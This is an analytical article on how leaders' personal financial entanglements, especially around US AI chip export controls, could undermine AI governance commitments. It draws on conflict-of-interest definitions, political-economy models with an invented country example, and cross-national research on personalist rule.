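# Personal financial entanglements of heads of state as a risk to AI governance commitments

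## What financial entanglement means, and how AI commitments are made and undone

Governments make promises about artificial intelligence (AI). They restrict who may buy the most powerful computer chips, assure other governments that they will guard those chips, and press companies to test AI systems before releasing them. Presidents, monarchs and prime ministers can often tighten or relax these promises. Some of these leaders, or their relatives, also own assets whose value depends on such decisions, such as shares in a chip maker or a firm whose main investor is a foreign government that wants to buy chips. The worry is that these private interests will lead them to weaken the promises. The best-documented cases concern US President Donald Trump, whose government also writes many of the most important rules for the trade in advanced chips.

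### Entanglement, conflict, bribery and appearance

A financial entanglement is a financial interest, held by a leader, a close relative or a family firm, that the leader's official decisions can affect. The term describes ownership and does not imply wrongdoing.

A conflict of interest involves a public duty as well as a private interest. A widely used definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Under its *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Sector*, officials have a conflict of interest when they have private interests that "could improperly influence the performance of their official duties". The conflict therefore exists whether or not the interest has any effect, and the OECD notes that a conflict is not in itself corruption. Family ties and outside loyalties count as well as money,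 so some conflicts of interest involve no financial entanglement.

In bribery, someone gives or promises an official something of value in return for an official act. An apparent conflict is the weakest of the four. The OECD uses the phrase for cases where a private interest seems able to sway the official but in fact cannot. The test in OECD slides (2026) is whether a reasonable observer could see a conflict, even if none exists.

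In an invented case, the country of Varra makes advanced AI chips, and its government decides which foreigners may buy them. The president's daughter owns a fifth of a data-centre company, and the investment fund of a neighbouring state, Osk, owns the rest. Osk is the counterparty, meaning that it has a private deal with the president's family and also wants something from the Varran government.

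The entanglement exists from the president's first day in office, because Varran chip policy can make the daughter richer or poorer. In March, Osk applies for a licence to buy 50,000 chips for the company, and the application goes to the president for a decision. The president now has a conflict of interest, whether the licence is signed or refused, and even if every adviser thinks that Osk should have the chips. If the fund had paid the daughter three times the market price for its shares, on the understanding that the licence would follow, that would be bribery, even if there were a good policy case for the licence. If the daughter had instead sold her whole stake to a stranger at a fair price two years before the election, but newspapers still described her as an owner, there would be only the appearance of a conflict, because the family would have nothing to gain.

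In another version of the case, Osk asks for no favours and pays a fair price, but the president approves the licence because it will make the daughter rich. This is not bribery, because nobody struck a bargain, but the OECD would call it misconduct or abuse of office because a private interest compromised the decision. Finding no bribe therefore does not show that the money made no difference. The absence of a crime is also weak evidence, since the main US conflict-of-interest statute does not cover the president.

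### Why governments control chips

Developers train and run advanced AI systems on very large numbers of specialised chips. Governments struggle to stop software and ideas from crossing borders, but chips are easier to control because someone has to make, sell and ship each one, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A government with authority over those companies therefore has some say over who can build a large AI system, and where.

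An export control is a rule that requires government permission to send certain goods abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the American controls on chips. BIS wrote that its 2022 and 2023 controls restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture the advanced chips that matter for military advantage. It gave a longer list of dangers in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), arguing that large amounts of computing power could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction, run cyber-espionage campaigns and spread disinformation. These are the government's explanations of its own rules, and they don't show how well the controls work.

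The November rule also addresses a gap in the older approach, which let Chinese companies that could not import chips rent time on chips in other countries. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a lot of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

Governments can also make access to chips conditional on safety measures. According to a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 aimed to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving access to buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures. A government that grants access without conditions gives up that leverage.

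In the U.S. Code, Congress told the executive to use export controls only after fully considering the effect on the economy, and only as far as necessary for purposes such as denying other countries a significant military gain that would harm American security. The same part of the Code ties national security to American technological leadership, and that leadership to American firms' competitiveness in world markets. An official can honestly cite the statute to support selling either more or fewer chips abroad, so it is hard to infer motive from the decision.

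### What kinds of promise are at stake

A state's own rules are formally the most binding kind of AI commitment. An exporter who ignores a licence requirement risks civil or criminal penalties, but only while the government keeps the requirement and chooses to enforce it.

Assurances between states are looser. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to deepen their cooperation on technology. The plans included a one-gigawatt AI data centre, part of a five-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morgan Lewis. The UAE has committed to protect sensitive American technology from diversion to buyers whom the United States wants to exclude. Courts can rarely enforce a framework like this, so each side keeps its word mainly because it expects to want something from the other again.

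Company promises are the least binding kind of AI commitment. A safety commitment is a promise to test, limit or oversee AI systems. When it is voluntary, like the 2026 White House accord with leading AI companies, the company can withdraw and the government can stop asking for it.

One kind of commitment often depends on another. BIS delivered part of the American side of the UAE framework in July 2026, when it changed its regulations so that approved buyers there could get chips without individual licences. If BIS can easily rewrite its regulations, it can just as easily deliver or withdraw what the United States has promised another country.

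### How easily the United States changes its chip rules

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president the power to control exports and requires the president to use it mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce may decide which items to control and which exports need a licence, and it alone investigates violations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes these powers in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

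The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires American agencies that want to change a regulation to publish a proposal, invite public comments and wait before the final rule takes effect. People harmed by the rule can often ask a court to review it. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls, with narrow exceptions, from both the notice-and-comment requirements and the Act's provisions on judicial review. The section still requires the president to notify two congressional committees in advance of proposed amendments to the export regulations and to explain the reasons for them.

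BIS rules can take effect quickly. Its rule on the UAE, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, went on public display in the Federal Register at 11:15 a.m. on 10 July 2026 and took effect the same day.

A decent argument for the exemption is that months of public notice before a new control would let buyers stockpile the goods. But the exemption also covers loosening controls, and buyers have no reason to stockpile chips before a restriction ends.

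BIS also does not always write its own rules. It announced in the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release. That rule mostly tightened controls, but the council serves the president directly, and a rule loosening them could be issued the same way.

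One of the three main ways a government can loosen a chip control is to rescind it, which means deleting it from the regulations. BIS did this to most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Rescission is the easiest of the three to study because it produces a public document with a date and stated reasons. The same document can also add controls. The one that removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement brought in new requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The long-term trend since October 2022 has been towards more control, "albeit in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

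The government can also leave a control in place and add exceptions to it. A licence exception lets buyers who meet its conditions receive controlled goods without a separate licence. Morgan Lewis stresses that the main exception for trusted destinations is not a blanket authorisation, since the item, destination, user and use must all qualify. An exception can instead take the form of a list of approved buyers, as in the UAE rule. Such a list deserves a closer look for entanglement than a general rule does, because it benefits particular firms and their owners. A very narrow permission may attract less scrutiny, because the Congressional Review Act requires agencies to report new rules to Congress but exempts those that address a single identified entity.

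The government can also stop enforcing a control without changing its text. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced in a press release that enforcement staff had instructions not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Fourteen months later, BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the regulation specified a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips, but that it was "only enforcing this license requirement" for some destinations. These were countries on certain American lists of concern, and companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent were in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

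Commerce argued that its announcement merely told the public how it meant to use its enforcement discretion. GAO replied in May 2026 that Commerce was acting as though it had already rescinded the rule, so the announcement was itself a rule and Commerce had to submit it to Congress. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, the practical effect was probably small because GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

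Non-enforcement also created doubt about a control that BIS meant to keep. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed a licence for these chips even when the company's office was in a third country. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule happened to move this requirement into the section that BIS then stopped enforcing, and exporters began to ask whether it still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did.

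The AI Diffusion Rule therefore spent eighteen months on the books without force. The Commerce Department at first promised a replacement, but in July 2026 a senior official told Congress that the administration no longer planned one. All of this has an ordinary explanation. Industry and American allies had protested against the rule, and new administrations often throw out what their predecessors did in their last week.

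BIS can suspend a control for a fixed time. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on certain listed foreign companies to their affiliates, and in November it paused the extension for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then lengthened the pause by two months, to 10 January 2027. BIS can also keep a licence requirement but change how officials judge the applications. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The bureau expected about a hundred more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect a refusal. It made both changes without prior notice and comment.

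### The question for the evidence

Because a president can loosen a control this quickly, and for reasons as broad as the statute allows, suspicious timing proves little. Suppose the president of Varra approves Osk's licence a week after the fund puts new money into the daughter's company. The timing is consistent with corruption, but it is equally consistent with a president who regards Osk as a valuable ally, inherited a half-finished plan to approve the sale, and would have signed even if the daughter had no stake. Finding out whether a private interest changed a real decision takes evidence of what the leader would have done without it, such as how other leaders with no money involved decided similar cases, or how the same leader treated countries that had never invested with the family.

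## Theory: how a leader's private interest could weaken a public commitment

Whether the daughter's stake would change the Varran president's decision depends on how much public harm the president would accept for a private gain. Economists built the standard model of this trade-off to explain tariffs.

### Policy with a price

Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, imagined industries bidding for trade protection from a government already in office. Each organised industry offers a schedule that attaches a payment to every policy the government might choose. The schedules are understandings rather than formal contracts. The government then picks the policy that maximises

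G = C + aW

where C is the total of the payments and W is the welfare of the public. The weight a is the number of dollars in payments that the government would give up to save the public one dollar. Politicians care about W because unhappy voters may remove them. They care about C because money buys advertising and because, as Grossman and Helpman (1995), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks*, noted, it sometimes adds to their personal fortunes.

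A lobby therefore has to pay the government the policy's cost to the public multiplied by *a*. If *a* is 10 and a tariff would cost the country $1m, the lobby must pay about $10m, and it will do so only if the tariff is worth more than that to it.

The payments do harm because only some of the people affected can organise. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, point out that if every citizen belonged to some lobby, the rival bids would together represent the public interest and the government would choose free trade. Chip policy is far from that case because the sellers and buyers of chips are few and know what a licence is worth to them, whereas the future victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack don't know who they are. A buyer's commercial rivals may still lobby against its licence.

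In the 1995 paper, Grossman and Helpman extended the model to two governments that negotiate with each other. They assumed that lobbies pay only their own government, because politicians often regard foreign gifts as tainted. A footnote drops this assumption, and all the money then goes to whichever government is more easily swayed. This second case is the relevant one for a chip agreement between Varra and Osk. Anyone who wanted looser terms would spend their whole budget on the more easily swayed leader, so one such leader might be enough to loosen the agreement.

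Critics of the model doubt that contributions buy policy, and suggest that they buy access to politicians instead. That objection is weaker against a financial entanglement. If the president's daughter owns part of a data-centre company, approving the company's chips makes her richer without any offer or promise, so her stake works like a payment schedule.

### An illustrative decision

The numbers in this example are invented. Osk applies for a licence that would harm the Varran public, and the president attempts to approve it if

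(1 − p)(b − wL) − qF > 0

Here b is the payment the family receives on approval, and L is the public loss. The weight w is what each public dollar is worth to the president, and has the same role as Grossman and Helpman's a. A check, such as a court or a legislature, blocks the approval with probability p. The president also suffers a penalty F with probability q, whether or not the approval goes through, because an attempt that comes to light can end a career even if it fails.

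If b is $60m, L is $2bn and w is 0.02, the public loss matters to the president as much as a private loss of $40m. With no checks, the president therefore gains a net $20m by approving the licence. The last column of the table gives the largest public loss the president would accept for the same $60m.

| Checks in place | President's net gain if L is $2bn | Largest loss that $60m can buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
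| None | +$20m | $3bn |
| Block only (p = 0.5) | +$10m | $3bn |
| Penalty only (q = 0.3, F = $50m) | +$5m | $2.25bn |
| Both | −$5m | $1.5bn |

The block alone stops half of the harmful licences but deters nobody, because the president loses nothing if an attempt fails. The penalty alone is too small to deter the president. They work better together because the block halves the president's expected gain without changing the expected penalty of $15m. Even with both, the president would take $60m for a licence that cost the public $1bn. Removing the temptation for every harmful licence would require raising the expected penalty to $30m, half the payment.

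Now suppose the licence would benefit Varra by $500m, so L is negative. The president values that benefit at $10m and approves the licence without any payment. If Osk's fund invests in the daughter's company anyway, perhaps because it likes the company or doesn't know that approval is coming, the public sees the investment and then the licence, just as it would if the money had bought the decision. In this model, a payment changes the outcome only when the licence is harmful and the harm is below the ceiling in the table. So an investigator who knows about the payment still has to work out whether the licence was bad for the country, and informed people disagree about that in the case of chip exports.

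### How much do governments care about the public?

A weight of 0.02 describes a president who would impose a $50 loss on the public for a little over $1. Economists have tried to measure the real weight. In the simplest version of the Grossman–Helpman model, the tariff rate t on a product satisfies

t / (1 + t) = (1/a) × (X/M) / e

where X/M is the ratio of domestic output to imports and e measures how strongly imports respond to price. Everything except a is observable, at least roughly, so a researcher can solve for it.

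*What Governments Maximize and Why* (Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga, 2009) estimates *a* for 54 countries, using tariffs in 28 industries between 1988 and 2000. The estimate is about 26 for the United States and 0.06 for Nepal, the lowest in the sample. An earlier study by Goldberg and Maggi, of American non-tariff trade barriers in 1983, put the weights at about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions. These weights imply that the government valued a dollar of public welfare as much as 49 dollars of contributions, so their 0.02 is not the same quantity as the 0.02 in the example.

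On these figures, the Varran president values private payments more, relative to public welfare, than any government in the sample. If the president gave public welfare the weight estimated for Nepal, Osk would have to pay more than $120m for its harmful licence. With the American weight, it would have to pay more than $52bn. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that $60m should not be enough to buy a decision this damaging anywhere.

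However, the estimates are only a rough guide to a single leader, because they describe whole governments setting tariffs over many years, and the money involved is mostly political funding rather than family wealth. Some of the rankings are also odd, with Brazil and Turkey far above Norway and the Netherlands. Overall, though, the estimates track an index of perceived corruption, with a rank correlation of 0.67.

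The president's decision also depends on how large the president thinks the loss will be. The harm from selling chips is uncertain, may take years to appear and may fall partly on other countries. A president who puts the expected loss at $2m instead of $2bn would take the $60m even with the American weight of 26, because the weighted loss would be only $52m. Underestimating the danger can therefore do as much damage as indifference to the public.

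### Who can block a decision, and who will punish it

The chance of a block, p in the example, depends on how many people have to agree. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is necessary for a change. In *Veto Players* he argues that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows or as their views move further apart. The distance between their views matters a great deal for entanglement. If the Varran security minister must countersign each chip licence but the president can dismiss the minister at will, the signature does little to raise p. American chip controls, with their exemptions from public notice and court review, have few veto players outside the executive branch.

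Adding veto players, whose consent is needed to change a rule, would not always make policy safer. It makes an existing strict control harder to weaken and a new one equally hard to introduce. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* weighs the credibility that many vetoes give a policy against the need to adapt it. Chip controls need frequent revision as products change, and requiring ten signatures for each revision might leave a dangerous chip uncontrolled for a year.

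Constraints can also benefit the ruler who accepts them. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied English kings who forced their subjects to lend them money and did not reliably repay it. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gained control over royal finance, and lenders became willing to lend the government far more. Its debt rose from about £1m in 1688 to nearly £17m in 1697.

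North and Weingast argue that a rule has quite different effects when a ruler can easily revise it than when nobody can. They say a ruler can make a promise credible by building a record of responsible behaviour or by submitting to constraints that leave no room for breaking it. They found that such a record rarely lasts, because a ruler who is short of money eventually breaks the agreement. An American assurance about chips rests mostly on the government's record, since a new regulation can undo it in a day. Private gain gives a leader another reason to break a promise, even when the treasury is full.

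The penalty depends on whether anyone is willing to impose it. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, 2004) models how rulers who plunder their countries stay in power when almost everyone else loses. In the model, the ruler taxes two groups of producers, who could remove the ruler together but not separately. If one group rebels, the ruler taxes it more heavily and uses the money to buy off the other. Each group foresees this, so neither rebels, and the ruler rarely has to pay anybody. The strategy works best for a ruler who has outside money, such as foreign aid or oil revenue, and whose opponents care mainly about the near future.

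The model is about countries with weak institutions, and a working court or a free election would limit the strategy. Part of its logic still applies to a democracy that grants chip licences one buyer at a time. Varran technology companies might all prefer a president who enforced the same rules for everyone. But a company that complains could lose its licence while a quieter competitor gets one, so each has a reason to keep silent, which makes a penalty less likely.

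### Tribute between ruling circles

*Further Back to the Future* (Goddard and Newman, 2025) applies similar ideas to relations between countries. In the usual picture of world politics, legally equal states pursue national interests. After 1945 a liberal order added shared rules and institutions. The paper proposes a third type of order, neo-royalism, in which the main actors are cliques. A clique is a small network of relatives, loyalists and wealthy businesspeople around a single leader. A dominant clique uses its country's power to collect money and deference from others, and it treats only the leaders of rival great cliques as equals.

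In North and Weingast's history, people stop lending to an unreliable ruler. Under neo-royalism, a ruler can profit from being unreliable. When tariffs or licences may change without warning, companies and governments will pay for exceptions, and arbitrary threats increase the demand for protection. Goddard and Newman compare this to a protection racket. In the slides *Global Governance in Times of International Order Transformation*, Newman (2025) describes the result as "Weaponized Interdependence for Parochial Concerns". Weaponised interdependence is the use of a central position in global networks, such as the dollar system, to coerce others. A country whose firms dominate advanced chips has such a position.

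Goddard and Newman cite a 2025 deal in which Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of revenue in exchange for better access to the Chinese market. They see the deal as a payment for an exception, which leaves a major company more dependent on the ruling clique. But the money was due to the government, not the Trump family, and a government with no private interests might also charge for a valuable permission because it wanted revenue. The deal is therefore good evidence that companies could buy exceptions from export controls, but weak evidence that anybody's private interest produced this one.

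Goddard and Newman describe neo-royalism as an ideal type, a simplified pattern to compare with the world, and say they do not aim to predict. Neo-royalism is hard to test as an explanation because payments to the treasury, deals with relatives and flattery can all count as tribute. A narrower claim would be that states with private ties to the leader's circle get chips on better terms than similar states without them. This claim is more useful because evidence could show it to be false.

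### Influence without a bargain

The leaders in these models know what they are doing. A private interest can also weaken a commitment when nobody intends it to.

Suppose that Varran analysts' estimates of the effect of Osk's licence range from a benefit of $500m to a loss of $2bn. A president whose daughter stands to gain may find the optimists more careful and the pessimists alarmist, and may sincerely conclude that the licence is good for the country. Experimenters have produced such self-serving judgement in the laboratory. Penalties do little to prevent it, because people who think they are acting honestly don't expect punishment. Giving the decision to somebody else would work better.

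Somebody else may still know who owns the company. A Varran licensing officer may move Osk's application to the top of the pile because a refusal could annoy the president, who might never hear of the file. An investigator would find no instruction, because the president never gave one. Recusal fails here if the deputy who takes over the decision owes their job to the president. A nervous official may also make the opposite error and hold up a licence that should be granted, to avoid suspicion of favouritism.

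Enforcement can also weaken far more quietly than it did when Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Varra could stop inspecting the data centres where the chips are supposed to be, or let an investigation of a family partner run out of time. Skipping an inspection doesn't require any veto player's agreement, and it may leave no document to date or challenge. In the example's terms, both p and q are low, so a leader who wanted to help a counterparty might well prefer this method. It is also the hardest to distinguish from ordinary gaps in enforcement, since inspectorates are often short of staff and every agency has to choose its cases.

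The remaining route is through allies, who may lose confidence in a commitment even if the leader makes every decision properly. Suppose Lorn, a country friendly to Varra, can stop its firms from selling chip-making equipment to a shared rival. This costs Lorn $300m a year in lost sales and brings it $500m in security, but only if Varra keeps its own controls. Lorn will take part if it puts the chance that Varra holds firm above 60 per cent. News of Osk's investment lowers Lorn's estimate from 70 per cent to 50. Lorn now expects a net loss and drops its controls, although the Varran president has never approved an improper licence. Disclosure would help if it showed that the family gained little, but would make things worse if it revealed a larger stake than Lorn had guessed.

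Allies may also deal differently with a leader they no longer expect to follow rules. Goddard and Newman point to August 2025, when European leaders went to Washington for an emergency meeting to plead their case on Ukraine. They take this as a sign that allies have begun to act like cliques themselves. Leaders have always held urgent meetings in wartime, so a single visit is weak evidence of such a shift.

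### When private and public interests agree

Defenders of entangled leaders can argue that a stake in business gives a leader a reason to want the country to prosper. The argument is plausible for chips, because the American export-control statute can justify either more or fewer sales. A president who owned shares in a chip maker might approve sales that were also good policy.

How closely private and public interests match depends partly on how broad the private stake is. If the Varran president's family owned 1 per cent of every company in the country, a policy that damaged the economy would cost the family money. But the president's daughter owns a fifth of one data-centre company, so she collects a large part of the company's gain while sharing in Varra's losses only as one citizen among millions.

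A second test is to change the facts but keep the stake the same. Suppose Osk's licence benefits Varra this year, but next year inspectors find the chips leaking to a hostile army. The public interest has reversed, but approval is still worth $60m to the family. The two interests matched while the commitment required no sacrifice, but they conflict when Varra needs to enforce it. A leader's stake is therefore very weak evidence of whether a sale is wise, because the leader would gain from the sale either way.

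A leader's financial stake can also favour tighter rules. A president who owned part of a Varran AI developer might want to deny chips to its foreign competitors, and could tighten controls further than security required. The theory predicts that leaders will be drawn towards whatever raises the value of their assets, so applying it requires knowing what the family owns, not just that it is rich.

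Entanglement can even make one promise more reliable. If the daughter's company needs Osk's goodwill for years, Osk can be fairly sure that the president will keep the chips coming. Lorn, which counted on Varra to cut off any buyer that leaked chips, then has reason to doubt that Varra would cut off Osk. But Osk's assurance is fragile, because it depends on the family keeping both its stake and the presidency.

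## Comparisons across countries: personalist rule, corruption and kept promises

In the theory, a private interest does the most damage where nobody can block a leader's decision or punish it afterwards. Countries differ widely in this, so researchers can check whether less constrained leaders are more corrupt and less reliable. Few countries publish full and comparable records of what their leaders' families own, so most of these studies instead compare how far power rests with one leader rather than with a party, an army or another institution. Political scientists call government dominated by one leader personalist rule. In the Varran example, such a study would measure how easily the president could approve Osk's licence, but not whether the president's daughter owned part of the buyer.

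### Measuring personal power

The political scientist Barbara Geddes sorted autocracies into three types, according to whether an army, a party or a single person held power. These fixed labels are awkward because the same party may control one leader and obey the next. Joseph Wright criticised them in the *Comparative Politics Newsletter* (2014) and proposed continuous measures, built from 25 variables, that could vary within a country over time.

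Geddes, Wright and Erica Frantz later produced a yearly index of personalism, building on their *Autocratic Regime Data Set*, which covers more than 200 autocratic regimes in 122 countries between 1946 and 2010. Coders answer eight questions about each regime in each year. Four concern whether the leader created a new ruling party, picks its executive committee, can treat that committee as a rubber stamp, and gives senior posts to personal loyalists. The other four concern whether the leader personally controls the security services, has set up armed units outside the regular army, promotes officers for loyalty, and jails or kills officers without a fair trial. A statistical model combines the answers into one score.

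None of the index's questions is about money, so a frugal dictator could score near the top and a corrupt one with a strong party near the bottom. Some answers also depend on judgement. A historian who knows that a ruler looted the treasury may be more likely to describe the ruling committee as a rubber stamp, and the index would then correlate with corruption partly because of how people coded it.

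Questions about jailed officers don't distinguish one democracy from another, so researchers who study elected leaders look at the ruling party instead. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Personalist ruling parties in democracies*, call a party personalist to the extent that it serves to advance the leader's career and the leader controls it more than other senior figures do. Their evidence includes whether the leader founded the party and what party and public offices the leader held before. Most of this evidence is settled before the leader takes power, so later conduct can't affect it. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, combined their own data with existing sources to score personalism in the world's democracies for each year from 1991 to 2020. Personalism rose in recent years, according to *How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies*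 (2021), in the *Journal of Democracy*.

In *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright argue that elected leaders now do more damage to democracy than coups, and that personalist parties make this easier. On their account, senior figures in an established party have careers and supporters of their own, so they can more easily refuse the leader. Senior figures in a personalist party owe their positions to the leader, and refusing may end their careers. In terms of the earlier model, a personalist party lowers both the chance that someone blocks a decision and the chance that someone punishes it.

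### Corruption

*Sources of Corruption in Authoritarian Regimes* (Chang and Golden, 2010) compares about 40 authoritarian regimes as they stood in 2000, using regression to estimate how corruption varied with each factor while holding the others constant. Personalist regimes, and hybrids with a personalist element, were more corrupt than single-party and military regimes. Wealthier countries were less corrupt, and countries rich in natural resources were more corrupt.

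The theory predicts this pattern, but the design is weak because a comparison at one date can't show whether a country became more corrupt after one person took control. Corruption may come first, since a ruler with plenty of stolen money can buy off the generals and party bosses who would otherwise share power. Chang and Golden thought their result helped to explain corruption in African countries, where personalist regimes arose after independence. But colonial rule may have left some of those countries with institutions too weak to prevent either one-man rule or theft, in which case personalism would be a symptom of that weakness.

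Chang and Golden also found less corruption among rulers who expected to stay in power longer. One explanation is that a ruler who expects to stay has a reason to leave the economy intact, whereas one who expects to go soon takes what is available now. A president in a final term also has little time left in office, but the two cases are only roughly comparable. An elected president usually expects to remain in the country, where a successor's prosecutors could bring charges, while the autocrats in the sample often could not count on surviving.

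Authoritarian rule does not make corruption inevitable either. Carothers, in *Taking Authoritarian Anti-Corruption Reform Seriously*, counted at least 25 substantial anti-corruption efforts by authoritarian regimes in recent decades, nine of them successful.

### Cooperation and kept promises

Earlier scholars had argued that democracies make good international partners because their leaders answer to others, cannot change policy at will and operate fairly openly. In *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez argued that single-party autocracies share some of these features, while personalist ones mostly lack them. Using records of events between pairs of states, they found that single-party regimes cooperated more than personalist ones.

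Regime type also affects whom a government works with. In a working paper on 14,995 draft resolutions at the United Nations General Assembly, Paul Bochtler found that autocracies co-sponsored fewer resolutions overall but preferred one another as partners. However, co-sponsoring a resolution requires little of a government, and a state that cooperates often can still break its most important promises.

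Research on alliances addresses more directly whether governments keep their word. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found that new leaders who depended on different domestic groups from their predecessors were more likely to abandon the military alliances they inherited, but that in democracies the change of supporters made little difference. A change in a leader's supporters can therefore affect a public commitment, and democratic institutions seem to weaken the effect. However, the study is about changes of leader, and an entangled president may acquire a new private interest halfway through a term while keeping the same voters and party.

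### Nuclear weapons

Of the subjects researchers have compared in this way, nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for advanced chips. Governments consider both technologies dangerous, restrict trade in both and rely on one another's promises of restraint. Most earlier studies had found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012), a draft of an article published in 2014, argued that this comparison hid the difference by grouping all autocracies together.

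Personalist dictators may be more likely than other rulers to seek nuclear weapons, for two reasons. First, they fear both foreign intervention and their own generals, and a strong army would make a coup easier. A nuclear programme lets them deter foreigners while leaving the new military power with scientists. Second, fewer people can object to the cost or the risk of sanctions. North Korea kept spending large sums on its programme in the 1990s while many of its people starved.

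To test this, Way and Weeks followed the world's countries from 1946 to 2009 and dropped each one from the data once it acquired the bomb. They used an earlier set of eight questions about personal rule, which classed Stalin and Mao as personalist but not Khrushchev. Scholars disagree about when some nuclear programmes began, so Way and Weeks ran every test on two lists of dates, one by Singh and Way and one by Jo and Gartzke. The table gives the main results from the draft. An odds ratio of 5 means the odds of seeking the bomb in a given year were five times as high under a personalist regime.

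| Measure | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalist regime-years spent seeking the bomb | 7% | 5.4% |
| Other regime-years spent seeking it | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds ratio, simplest model | 11 | 25 |
| Odds ratio with economic controls, excluding the smallest economies | 5 | 6 |
| Number of programmes started | 17 | 15 |
| Relative risk of starting a programme, across models | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.4 to 3.2 |

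The odds ratios fall sharply between the two models. According to Way and Weeks, almost all of the drop comes from excluding the years after 2000, for which they lacked economic data. If one decade matters that much, a few countries probably account for a large part of the estimate. But the effect remained when they removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

Long, unsuccessful programmes could also inflate the odds ratios, since Libya alone spent 33 years seeking the bomb by Singh and Way's dates. The last row of the table avoids this problem by counting only the start of each programme, but that leaves very few events to study. For the lowest figure using Singh and Way's dates, 2.49, the published standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about 0.9 to 6.7. Personalist regimes might therefore be no more likely than others to start a programme, or several times as likely.

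With so few programme starts, a few coding decisions can change the result substantially. If personalist regimes made up a fifth of all the years in the data and began seven of the 17 programmes, they would start programmes at 2.8 times the rate of other regimes. Reclassifying two of those seven regimes as non-personalist would lower the figure to about 1.7. Researchers do disagree about how to code actual cases. Way and Weeks did not code Iran as personalist even under Ayatollah Khomeini, although many scholars would, and Jo and Gartzke do not count Libya as having had a weapons programme.

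Proliferation research as a whole has had trouble with prediction. Mark Bell re-examined the statistical literature to test whether its explanations held up across many models and could predict cases outside the original data. He found no variable that consistently did so, but warned that a weak correlation doesn't prove that a factor has no effect. In *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, Solingen and Malnight (2023) discuss Bell's work and agree that the literature has more explanations than cases. They add that many studies use poor stand-ins for the political ideas they claim to test.

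A hostile neighbour might lead a country both to seek nuclear weapons and to let one leader take control. Causation could also run the other way, because a secret programme gives a ruler money and a loyal security force, which would raise the personalism score. Way and Weeks controlled for the number of neighbouring countries because a leader can't change it, but it is a rough measure of danger.

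Even if the estimates are right, they are little help in predicting what any particular ruler will do, because personalist regimes were not seeking nuclear weapons in at least 93 per cent of the years in the sample. Concentrated power can also make it easier for a ruler to abandon a weapons programme as well as to pursue one. In Libya, Gaddafi sought the bomb for decades, then gave up the effort in 2003 without having to persuade a parliament.

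The motive that Way and Weeks describe is also survival in power rather than money. A Varran president who loosened chip controls to help the daughter's company would instead be supplying a dangerous technology to somebody else for profit. The study is better evidence that constraints matter than that private wealth matters.

### Kleptocracy across borders

Research on kleptocracy, in which rulers use the state to enrich themselves, deals with money directly. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (2022), by Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers, matched World Bank payments to 22 highly aid-dependent countries with quarterly data on money that people and firms from those countries held in foreign banks. When a country received aid worth 1 per cent of its annual output, its deposits in havens known for secrecy, such as Switzerland, grew by about 3.4 per cent more than those of a country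 that received none. Deposits in other financial centres didn't rise. The paper estimated that about 7.5 cents of each aid dollar leaked into the havens on average.

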